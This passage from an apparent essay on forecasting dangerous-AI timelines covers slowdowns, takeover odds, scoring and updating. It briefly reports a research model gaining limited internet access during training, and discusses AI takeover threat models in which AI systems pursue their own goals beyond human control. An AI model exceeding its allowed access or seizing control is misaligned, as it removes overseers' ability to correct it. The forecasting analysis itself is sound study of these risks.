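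Harms argues in part that an AI due in three years can be decades late but can't be more than three years early. The size of the typical delay is harder to estimate, as is whether a given shock would cause one. Harms thought a blockade of Taiwan by August 2027 was decently likely and expected the resulting shortages to slow AI down. But in the same scenario, the American government starts pushing rival labs to work together, and AI researchers find ways around the chip shortage. A government that fears losing a war might also spend far more on AI and worry less about safety. The war scenario should therefore include some chance of an earlier arrival.

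### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, also allow for disruptions, but they multiply probabilities along a single chain of steps. They estimate the chance of each step by 2043, assuming the earlier steps have happened. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale.

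| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
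| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The probabilities of the ten steps multiply to 0.4%. The last five steps concern disruptions, and the chance that all five go well is 38%. The other five multiply to about 1.1%, which is roughly the framework's forecast conditional on no disruptions. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from the steps about the technology and its cost.

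The probabilities for disruptions already account for how likely each one is to delay AGI. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose that depressions occur about once every 200 years, which gives roughly a 10% chance of a depression within 20 years. They give a depression a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043, so the chance of derailment is 5%.

People often object that a long enough chain of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, while ten at 80% give 11%, so underestimating every step by ten percentage points cuts the result by more than two thirds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say the method is still fair if the chain doesn't overlook other routes to the same result and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

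They think their estimates pass both tests. Their steps don't depend on a particular algorithm, and assuming the earlier steps succeed changes some of their probabilities quite a lot. For instance, they expect that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does.

That answers the objection in principle, but some of the probabilities still look too low. The robot step already assumes AGI that learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour. Such AGIs could do much of the engineering, so a 40% chance of failure seems high. The second step, learning faster than people, may also be unnecessary. An AI that learned a job as slowly as a person would need to learn it only once, because developers could copy the trained system.

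The 16% for cost has the largest effect on the result, and it depends heavily on a disputed guess about how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, with several orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. Cotra's central estimate was 10^15, at least 100,000 times lower.

Even if the 0.4% were right, it wouldn't be a forecast for minimal menace AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that cost and versatility are irrelevant if a superintelligence can destroy humanity with a single exceptional feat. The steps about cheap operation, robots and mass production are then unnecessary, and multiplying the remaining probabilities (60% × 40% × 38%) gives about 9%. An AI that relied on having millions of copies would still need them to be fairly cheap, so the right figure on their assumptions depends on how the AI would cause the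 catastrophe.

### Slowdowns that follow fast progress

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risks of regulation and war to rise sharply if AGI looks close. People would fear for their jobs, and a country like Russia might lash out if it expected American AGI to make its army and exports worthless. If this is right, slowdowns are most likely in the worlds where AI would otherwise arrive soonest, which makes it easy to misuse the mixture formula.

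Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, minimal menace AI arrives by 2030 unless people delay it past then, and there is a 60% chance that they do, because fast progress alarms them. If progress is slow, the AI arrives after 2030 whatever people do, and nobody tries to delay it.

The overall chance of a slowdown is then 30%, and the chance of arrival by 2030 would be 50% if people left development alone. The AI arrives by 2030 only if progress is fast and people let it continue, which has a probability of 50% × 40%, or 20%. Multiplying 50% by the overall 70% chance of no slowdown gives 35%, which is too high because a slowdown is more likely when progress is fast.

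The formula should use the probability of arrival among the worlds where no slowdown happens, which is 20% divided by 70%, or about 29%, not 50%. In many of these no-slowdown worlds, AI progress was already slow, so nobody saw a need for a slowdown.

Technical models such as the AI Futures Project's mostly estimate conditional timelines, meaning when AI would arrive if people left development alone. A forecaster who starts from one of these models should estimate how likely a slowdown is if progress is as fast as the model predicts. That probability could be much higher than the overall chance of a slowdown.

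### Evidence from 2026

The past year provides some evidence about whether people will slow AI down, because OpenAI twice paused some work on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

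These pauses show that a leading company will stop when something goes wrong, but they lasted less than a month in total and affected only one company. Since the arrival date depends on the fastest developer, they may not have delayed it at all. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. If later incidents follow the same pattern, they will lead to short pauses and better containment and have little effect on a timeline measured in years.

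A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

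Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because gains from reinforcement learning mostly don't show up in text prediction. An agreement on a limit is more likely than it was a year ago, now that two rivals are discussing one in public, but they don't yet agree on what to measure.

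Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thought fixing security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admitted few people share his view and didn't say where anyone at the two companies stands.

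A year of that pause would delay the AI by less than a year, because developers could still build larger computers. In the earlier worked example, effective compute grows by 1.08 OOM a year, of which algorithms provide 0.48. Losing a year of algorithmic progress would delay the AI by 0.48/1.08 of a year, or a little over five months. If algorithms instead improve 10x a year and compute grows 5x, the delay is about seven months. These figures assume that every leading developer takes part and that progress afterwards is no faster than before.

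American politics has become somewhat more favourable to regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. Trump said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

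Many possible AI laws would also not change the arrival date. Voters have worried about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Congress could act on all three without limiting what the labs train. A law that did limit training might take effect too late to affect the earliest dates in the forecast.

Christiano thinks progress is unlikely to slow by itself, and sees "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). So a slowdown before 2030 would probably have to be deliberate or caused by a large shock. A reasonable guess might be a 10–20% chance that deliberate action delays all the leading developers by six months or more during 2027. The chance over five years should be a good deal higher, especially if a serious accident frightens people.

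### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and in the same post they called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, to keep one from arriving so soon. These positions are consistent because the forecast is conditional on no such slowdown. If people heed the warning and the AI arrives much later, the forecast won't have been wrong.

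An unconditional forecast has to account for how people react to the forecast itself. In the earlier example, minimal menace AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, so a 25% chance of a slowdown gives an overall probability of 50%. Now suppose governments read the forecast, and the chance of a slowdown becomes 10% plus half of the published probability. Publishing 50% raises the chance of a slowdown to 35%, which lowers the true probability to 46%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 47%. Publishing it makes the chance of a slowdown one third, and two thirds of 60% plus one third of 20% is about 47%.

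Real forecasts rarely have that much influence, and some may speed up AI development, since an early date can attract investors or persuade a government that it has to win a race. A forecaster who wants a pause may prefer an alarming number, and so may a company trying to raise money. Publishing the conditional forecast and the chance of a slowdown separately makes both easier to check.

### Catastrophe given arrival

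The conditions so far affect when the AI arrives. A forecaster can also estimate the probability of catastrophe *given* that the AI has arrived. To get the overall probability of catastrophe, they multiply the chance that the AI arrives in each period by the chance that it leads to catastrophe if it arrives then, and add up the results.

Lifland once did this for AGI, in a table old enough to include arrival before 2025:

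| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of existential catastrophe if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The total is no more certain than Lifland's initial guess of about 50%. He built the table by roughly translating that guess into estimates for separate periods, and checked that the sum agreed with it. The slow decline in the third column is more informative. Lifland thought later arrival would help mainly by giving researchers more time for difficult technical work. He was less sure that it would help people coordinate, because developers who didn't care about safety might be ahead by then.

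With these conditional risks, even a large change in the timeline has a modest effect on the total risk. Suppose a forecaster now gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2030, 25% in the 2030s, 10% between 2040 and 2060 and 5% after that. The total risk rises from about 50% to 57%. The effect would probably be larger on Harms's estimates, since he says that he and Kokotajlo are both much less worried about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030 than if it arrives before.

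The table also has no separate row for AGI never arriving. If 10 of the 38 percentage points for "after 2060" belonged under "never", the total probability of catastrophe from AGI would fall by 4.5 points to about 46%.

A reader can split Carlsmith's 5% estimate in the same way, because its first step is the chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070. He put that at 65%, and the remaining steps at 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if such systems become feasible by then.

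In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Earlier arrival can't fully explain the increase, because even certainty that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 would give only 8% with the old values for the other steps. Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about what happens after arrival. If he still put the chance of feasibility by 2070 at 65%, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe given arrival rose to more than 15%.

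### Christiano's odds

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year and about 50% within three. The 50% applied if labs failed to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). Christiano himself made several different assumptions in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and in a lecture in Toronto a week earlier.

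| Christiano's estimate | Event | Period | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | One year | Nothing stated, so it seems to allow for possible precautions |
| "Significantly more than a 10% risk" | AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| "Maybe a 1/3 chance" | Superintelligence | One year | Development continues on its current path and doesn't slow |
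| "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible |

The coin flip depends on a stricter condition than "labs fail to take proactive steps" suggests. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes Christiano describing a world that builds AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". Labs could take some proactive steps and still go too fast to avoid much of the danger. Wilkins also says the coin flip covers "the next year or so", whereas Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports from the lecture that it covers three years.

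Christiano told the audience that he hoped the real figure was lower, because he hoped governments would slow AI development sharply, but that even then the risk would remain "exceptionally high". In the interview, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called it "pretty likely" that people will need to slow the process somehow, but he didn't give a probability that they will.

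The 10% estimate for one year is unconditional, but the 50% estimate for three years assumes the fastest possible development, so they don't belong on the same curve. Putting them on one would imply that the hazard rate jumps from 10% in the first year to about 25% a year afterward. The one-year estimate that also assumes the fastest development is "significantly more than" 10%. If that means about 20%, the hazard rate is roughly constant at 21% a year, so the apparent jump could come entirely from combining the two kinds of estimate.

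The same problem arises if we divide the 10% chance of takeover by the one-third chance of superintelligence to get a 30% risk given superintelligence. The one-third figure is conditional on development not slowing, while the 10% seems to include worlds where it does. If development continues at full speed, the risk given superintelligence could be well above 30%. Some takeovers might also happen without superintelligence, and a system built within the year might take over only after the year ends.

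Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much a forecast can depend on assumptions about efforts to prevent an AI takeover. He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, and about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, because companies might fix much of the problem just to make a good product, and nobody can cleanly separate that from a policy response. "Full speed" in the 2026 estimates is similarly ambiguous, since it could include a company that pauses for two weeks after an accident.

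The takeover odds are most useful to a minimal menace forecast as a lower limit. Wells quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. If such a takeover would be permanent, AI has to cross the minimal menace threshold before it can happen. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of takeover within a year should therefore give at least a 10% chance that minimal menace AI will exist by then. If they also accept the one-third chance of superintelligence, their forecast conditional on no slowdown should be at least a third.

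## Testing and updating a distribution

If AI has not taken over by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence about whether Christiano's 10% was a good forecast, because forecasts of 1% and 20% would fit that outcome almost as well. Forecasts of minimal menace AI are even harder to check, since a lab could build one without anyone noticing. Before the outcome is known, a reader can judge a forecast only by its shorter-range predictions, whether its probabilities are consistent with each other, and how it changes over time.

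### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores 0, and lower probabilities score lower. A probability of 0% scores minus infinity, so it is unwise to give any conceivable date a probability of zero.

Forecasters get the best log score on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 30% likely can expect a score of −0.61 if they say 30%, but −0.76 if they say 10% to sound moderate.

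Suppose forecaster A gives minimal menace AI a 4% chance of arriving in year 1, 8% in year 2 and 12% in year 3. Forecaster B gives 30%, 30% and 15%.

| What happens | A's probability | A's score | B's probability | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of year 1 | 96% | −0.04 | 70% | −0.36 |
| No arrival by the end of year 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 40% | −0.92 |
| Arrival in year 3 | 12% | −2.12 | 15% | −1.90 |

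A's lead after the first year is 0.32, the natural logarithm of the ratio between 96% and 70%. That ratio is about 1.4, so someone who began by trusting A and B equally should now trust A 1.4 times as much as B, or 58% to 42%. One year without the AI arriving is therefore very weak evidence about which forecaster is better, even when they disagree this much. If the AI arrives in year 3, B will have the better score.

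The comparison is fair only if both forecasters divide time into the same intervals. Someone who forecasts each month has to give smaller probabilities than someone who forecasts whole years, and would look worse even if their forecast were equally good.

### A year without arrival

When a year passes and the AI hasn't arrived, the forecaster removes that year's probability and scales up the rest to total 100%. B has 70% left after year 1, so the 30% on year 2 becomes 43%, the 15% on year 3 becomes 21%, and the remaining 25% becomes 36%.

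B's median moves from year 2 to year 3, although B has learned only that a year passed without arrival. The chance of arrival by the end of year 3 falls from 75% to 64%. A median can therefore slip by a year every year because the forecaster is updating correctly, though critics often think the forecaster is changing the prediction to avoid being wrong.

This calculation assumes that people would know if the AI had arrived. If evaluators had only a 60% chance of noticing it, B should keep 12 of the 30 percentage points on year 1, for the case where the AI exists but nobody has noticed it. Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% gives a 15% chance that the AI is already here and a 37% chance, instead of 43%, that it arrives in year 2.

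The forecaster also has to update on any news from that year, such as a model that was more or less capable than expected. This news usually matters more than the fact that AI did not reach minimal menace that year.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many checkable predictions about the years before its dramatic events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data suggested about 75%.

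The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI take over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, AI would reach that point after 32 months, in late 2027. Superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The individual measures behind the 65% varied a good deal. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. AI's help to software researchers was behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start.

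The grade also depends on the choice of baseline and averaging method, which have little to do with AI. METR's coding time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure from about 65% to 75%, or to 84% using the median, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that was a worse measure.

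By August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. They had by then dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, so some of the improvement may come from dropping them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was less accurate about mid-2026 than about early 2026. In its account of mid-2026, China consolidates its AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened.

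*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found that the scenario's August predictions were coming true by the end of September, and put progress at about a month behind. That is a large delay for a five-month forecast. If progress kept taking six months for every five predicted, an event due in January 2027 would come about four months late.

According to the same check, these were the easiest predictions to verify. The frightening predictions in *AI 2027* are about what happens after AI automates coding, and hardly any prediction about 2025 tests them.

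### Inputs that can be checked early

A forecast's inputs can often be checked long before the date it predicts. Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress, but according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* her estimates of developers' spending and computation per dollar were close. A reader who checked each input separately after a few years would have known which one to replace and whether the predicted date would move earlier or later.

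Forecasters can check whether the parts of a forecast agree without waiting for events. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027. The model run with his inputs gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026. In most scenarios with an Automated Coder in January, there would presumably already be a large speed-up in November, so the two estimates fit together poorly. They don't strictly contradict each other, because faster coding only partly speeds up overall progress and he had adjusted the first figure by hand.

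Lifland and colleagues later derived a speed-up of that size from METR's report, so the 4% forecast can be scored. If it were certain that the true speed-up is at least 1.7x, the forecast would score −3.2 or worse. But METR's estimate is uncertain. If the true speed-up is equally likely to be above or below 1.7x, the forecast's average score is −1.6, compared with −0.9 for a forecast of 20%.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster sees a 4% event happen one time in 25, but this miss was in the most important part of the model, the effect of AI on AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), changes to that part were the main reason the group's median for full coding automation had moved three to five years later since April 2025. The group was probably right to fix the errors it found, but the corrected model still predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

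### How forecasters have done on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best-known test of forecasters on AI. Language models did significantly better than the participants expected on tests of competition mathematics, exam knowledge and reading long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. The Institute also found that both superforecasters and experts overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

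Recent forecasters have predicted benchmark results more accurately than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, most of them early in their careers. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Best known at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
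| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecasts were off partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. But the threefold growth many respondents expected would have raised even the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, to only $19 billion.

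The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI's models met the higher level in all three. The average log score is −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 from forecasting 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to conclude much, but an error like the low weapons forecast would matter in a minimal menace forecast.

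Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can predict benchmark scores well and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI timelines differ by decades, largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a less reliable guide to AGI than Lifland does.

The best intermediate questions are those on which rival forecasters disagree. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* looks for such questions. It expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but also expects that by early 2027 AI will speed up research engineering about twofold and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. People can check those last two predictions sooner than the AGI prediction, and with less argument. Anthropic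 never made clear what probability it gave its prediction, so no one can score it.

### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Kokotajlo has published forecast dates often enough for readers to track how they change. The earlier entries below come from the AI Futures Project's record of its members' forecasts.

| Forecast made | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
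| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Some time in 2027 is likely |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (the group's range) |

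Between January and August, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier. This is the cleanest comparison, but it is still imperfect because the group decided in August that all its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied some allowance for slowdowns, which not every member was making.

The reasons for the moves also differ. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. But he also changed his mind about the target, which no measurement could have determined. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

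### Why expected updates cancel out

A forecaster who expects the next piece of evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average should adjust it now. Suppose a forecaster gives minimal menace AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2029, and an evaluator is about to publish a report. The forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the report will be alarming, in which case they would raise their estimate to 60%. If the report is reassuring, they must lower it to 20%, because 25% of 60% plus 75% of 20% is 30%. If they expect to stay at 30% after a reassuring report, their present estimate is too low.

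The possible changes to the forecast average zero when weighted by their probabilities, but they needn't be equally likely. Here the forecaster should expect a small fall three times out of four.

Mowshowitz accuses many people of breaking this rule in November. He asks what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the labs were already saying about their pace, and thinks much of their update should have come months earlier. He is right about people who would have predicted METR's result if asked. Lifland and colleagues have a better excuse because their model hadn't predicted it, though one can still ask why they trusted the model that much.

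A long run of moves in one direction is a warning sign. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. It moved earlier five times in a row, even though medians tend to move later as uneventful years pass. He has said that in 2021 he was discounting short timelines because people who worry about AI tend to hold them. In hindsight, he discounted them too much, and each later move partly corrected this. After April 2025 his median moved later, to 2033 and then 2035, before moving earlier again in 2026.

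Swings in both directions are harder to interpret, but there is a rough test for the probability that something happens by a fixed date. If a forecast starts at 20% and ends at 0% or 100%, the squares of its changes should add up, on average, to 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A move from 20% to 50% after one striking report adds 0.09, which is large but reasonable. Ten moves back and forth between 20% and 50% add up to 0.9, which suggests that the forecaster overreacts to each new model.

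By that standard Kokotajlo's record looks fairly ordinary. He moved his date much later once and much earlier once. Those moves show that his uncertainty was real, but they don't show that his current date is wrong or that he will move it later next time because he moved it earlier last time.

Forecasters who don't build models have moved in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both the experts and the superforecasters on its panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

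### Broad distributions and the plans that fit them

Since dates move this much, Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow forecast is assuming there is almost no chance that the others see something they missed. Many of those well-informed people also hold wide distributions. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to a hundred years away.

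Ord focuses mainly on what this uncertainty means for planning. A minister who hears that experts are unsure may choose whichever date is convenient, or wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much. Ord argues that governments should prepare for early arrival, but that some people should also work on things that take years to pay off, such as starting a new research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

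That figure depends heavily on the forecast. For someone who gives a 60% chance of arrival within five years, the book keeps only 40% of its value in expectation, so it has to be worth two and a half times as much as the best quick project to match it.

One person who replied to Ord accepted the broad distribution but thought most people should focus on its early part. Work aimed at the next few years is easier to plan, because the world will look much as it does now, and it tends to stay useful if AI comes later, more so than long-term work does if AI comes soon. Ord favors a portfolio in which the community covers every period and each person works where they fit best. The two views differ less than they seem to, and mostly over how likely AI is to come in the next few years.

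Another objection was that Ord's milestone is too vague, because people will argue for years over whether AI could take over the world. Ord agreed but had not found a precise substitute. Forecasters could instead predict when AI will automate 99% of remote jobs, but they would end up worrying about the last 1% and would still have to work out how that date relates to the danger. The minimal menace milestone is also vague and hard to replace with a precise one.

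A distribution spread over a century scores badly if the AI arrives in 2028, just as a narrow one does if the AI arrives outside its range. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to start with a wide distribution, but evidence such as METR's should still be able to narrow it.

One suggestion for presenting a forecast to ordinary people was to give the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do for admission test scores. Someone else thought three numbers would confuse nine people out of ten. Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

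### The year of 10% probability

Greg Colbourn argues in *AI Risk timelines* (2026) that the headline figure should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that the world should treat that year as the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligence. He says humanity would do far more to prepare for a 10% chance of aliens landing this year than it is now doing about AI. He took his figure from a site that combines forecasts from several prediction platforms. The site's 80% interval for AGI began in 2027, which implied a 10% chance of AGI before the end of 2026.

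A commenter objected that the underlying questions don't describe a dangerous system. A harmless AI could meet the criteria of one Metaculus question, which are to pass a version of the Turing test, do well at school mathematics, resolve ambiguous pronouns and learn an old video game.

Colbourn replied that he had left out a step, which he then added to the post: a system general enough to do all these things could also automate AI research, and the resulting superintelligence would be the lethal part. He pointed out that the question requires a single unified system, not several programs combined. The commenter answered that a developer could train one network on those four tasks. Colbourn accepted this, though he noted that nobody seemed to have done it. He said the best criterion would be AI that does AI research as well as the top people at the leading companies. But waiting to see whether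 a system met it might mean passing the point of no return.

The commenter's argument about the question is stronger. Colbourn is right that the early part of the curve matters most for precautions, but the 10th percentile has to be for the right event.

The 10% year is awkward as a public deadline, though. For someone who thinks the hazard rate is a steady 10% a year, it is always the current year, so they would announce a new deadline every January. If 2026 ends without AGI, Colbourn's 10% will score −0.11, which is hardly a failure, but many people will hear that the deadline passed and nothing happened. Publishing probabilities for a few fixed dates, such as the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040, would be safer because readers could see how the forecast changed and score it.

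### Whether more precision would change anything

Some people think forecasters should spend less time testing and updating their timelines. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that the risk has been high enough to act on for years, and that a good plan shouldn't depend on each new estimate. On this view, people who react to new estimates abandon projects that would have had their greatest effect in 2029, then lose months looking for faster ones, which are usually worse.

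Many decisions don't require a precise forecast. Suppose a security upgrade costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if minimal menace AI arrives by 2030. The upgrade is worth buying at any probability above 5%, so a forecast of 30% leads to the same decision as a forecast of 50%.

Other decisions do depend on the number, including Ord's choice about whether to write a book. A critic of the PauseAI argument also pointed out that most officials don't yet believe dangerous AI could come within a decade, and that careful forecasts have helped persuade some of them. The reply was that forecasts frighten people and invite quibbling about dates. Forecasts seem to have both effects, and a forecaster can limit the quibbling by saying which decisions the forecast is meant to inform.

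### Faults to look for

- The forecast doesn't name its event, or the event changes between one update and the next.
- Someone has compared a most likely year with a median, or with a model's output at median inputs.
- The condition about slowdowns is missing, or the curve mixes conditional and unconditional figures.
- "Never" has no probability, so the curve climbs to 100%.
- The curve starts at zero on the day of publication, although the AI might already exist.
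- The forecaster added or subtracted medians to get the time between two milestones.
- Several methods agree, but they all draw on the same report or the same company's staff.
- The forecaster treated an uncertain estimate, such as a 1.7x speed-up, as an exact measurement.
- Time has passed and nobody has rescaled the remaining probability.
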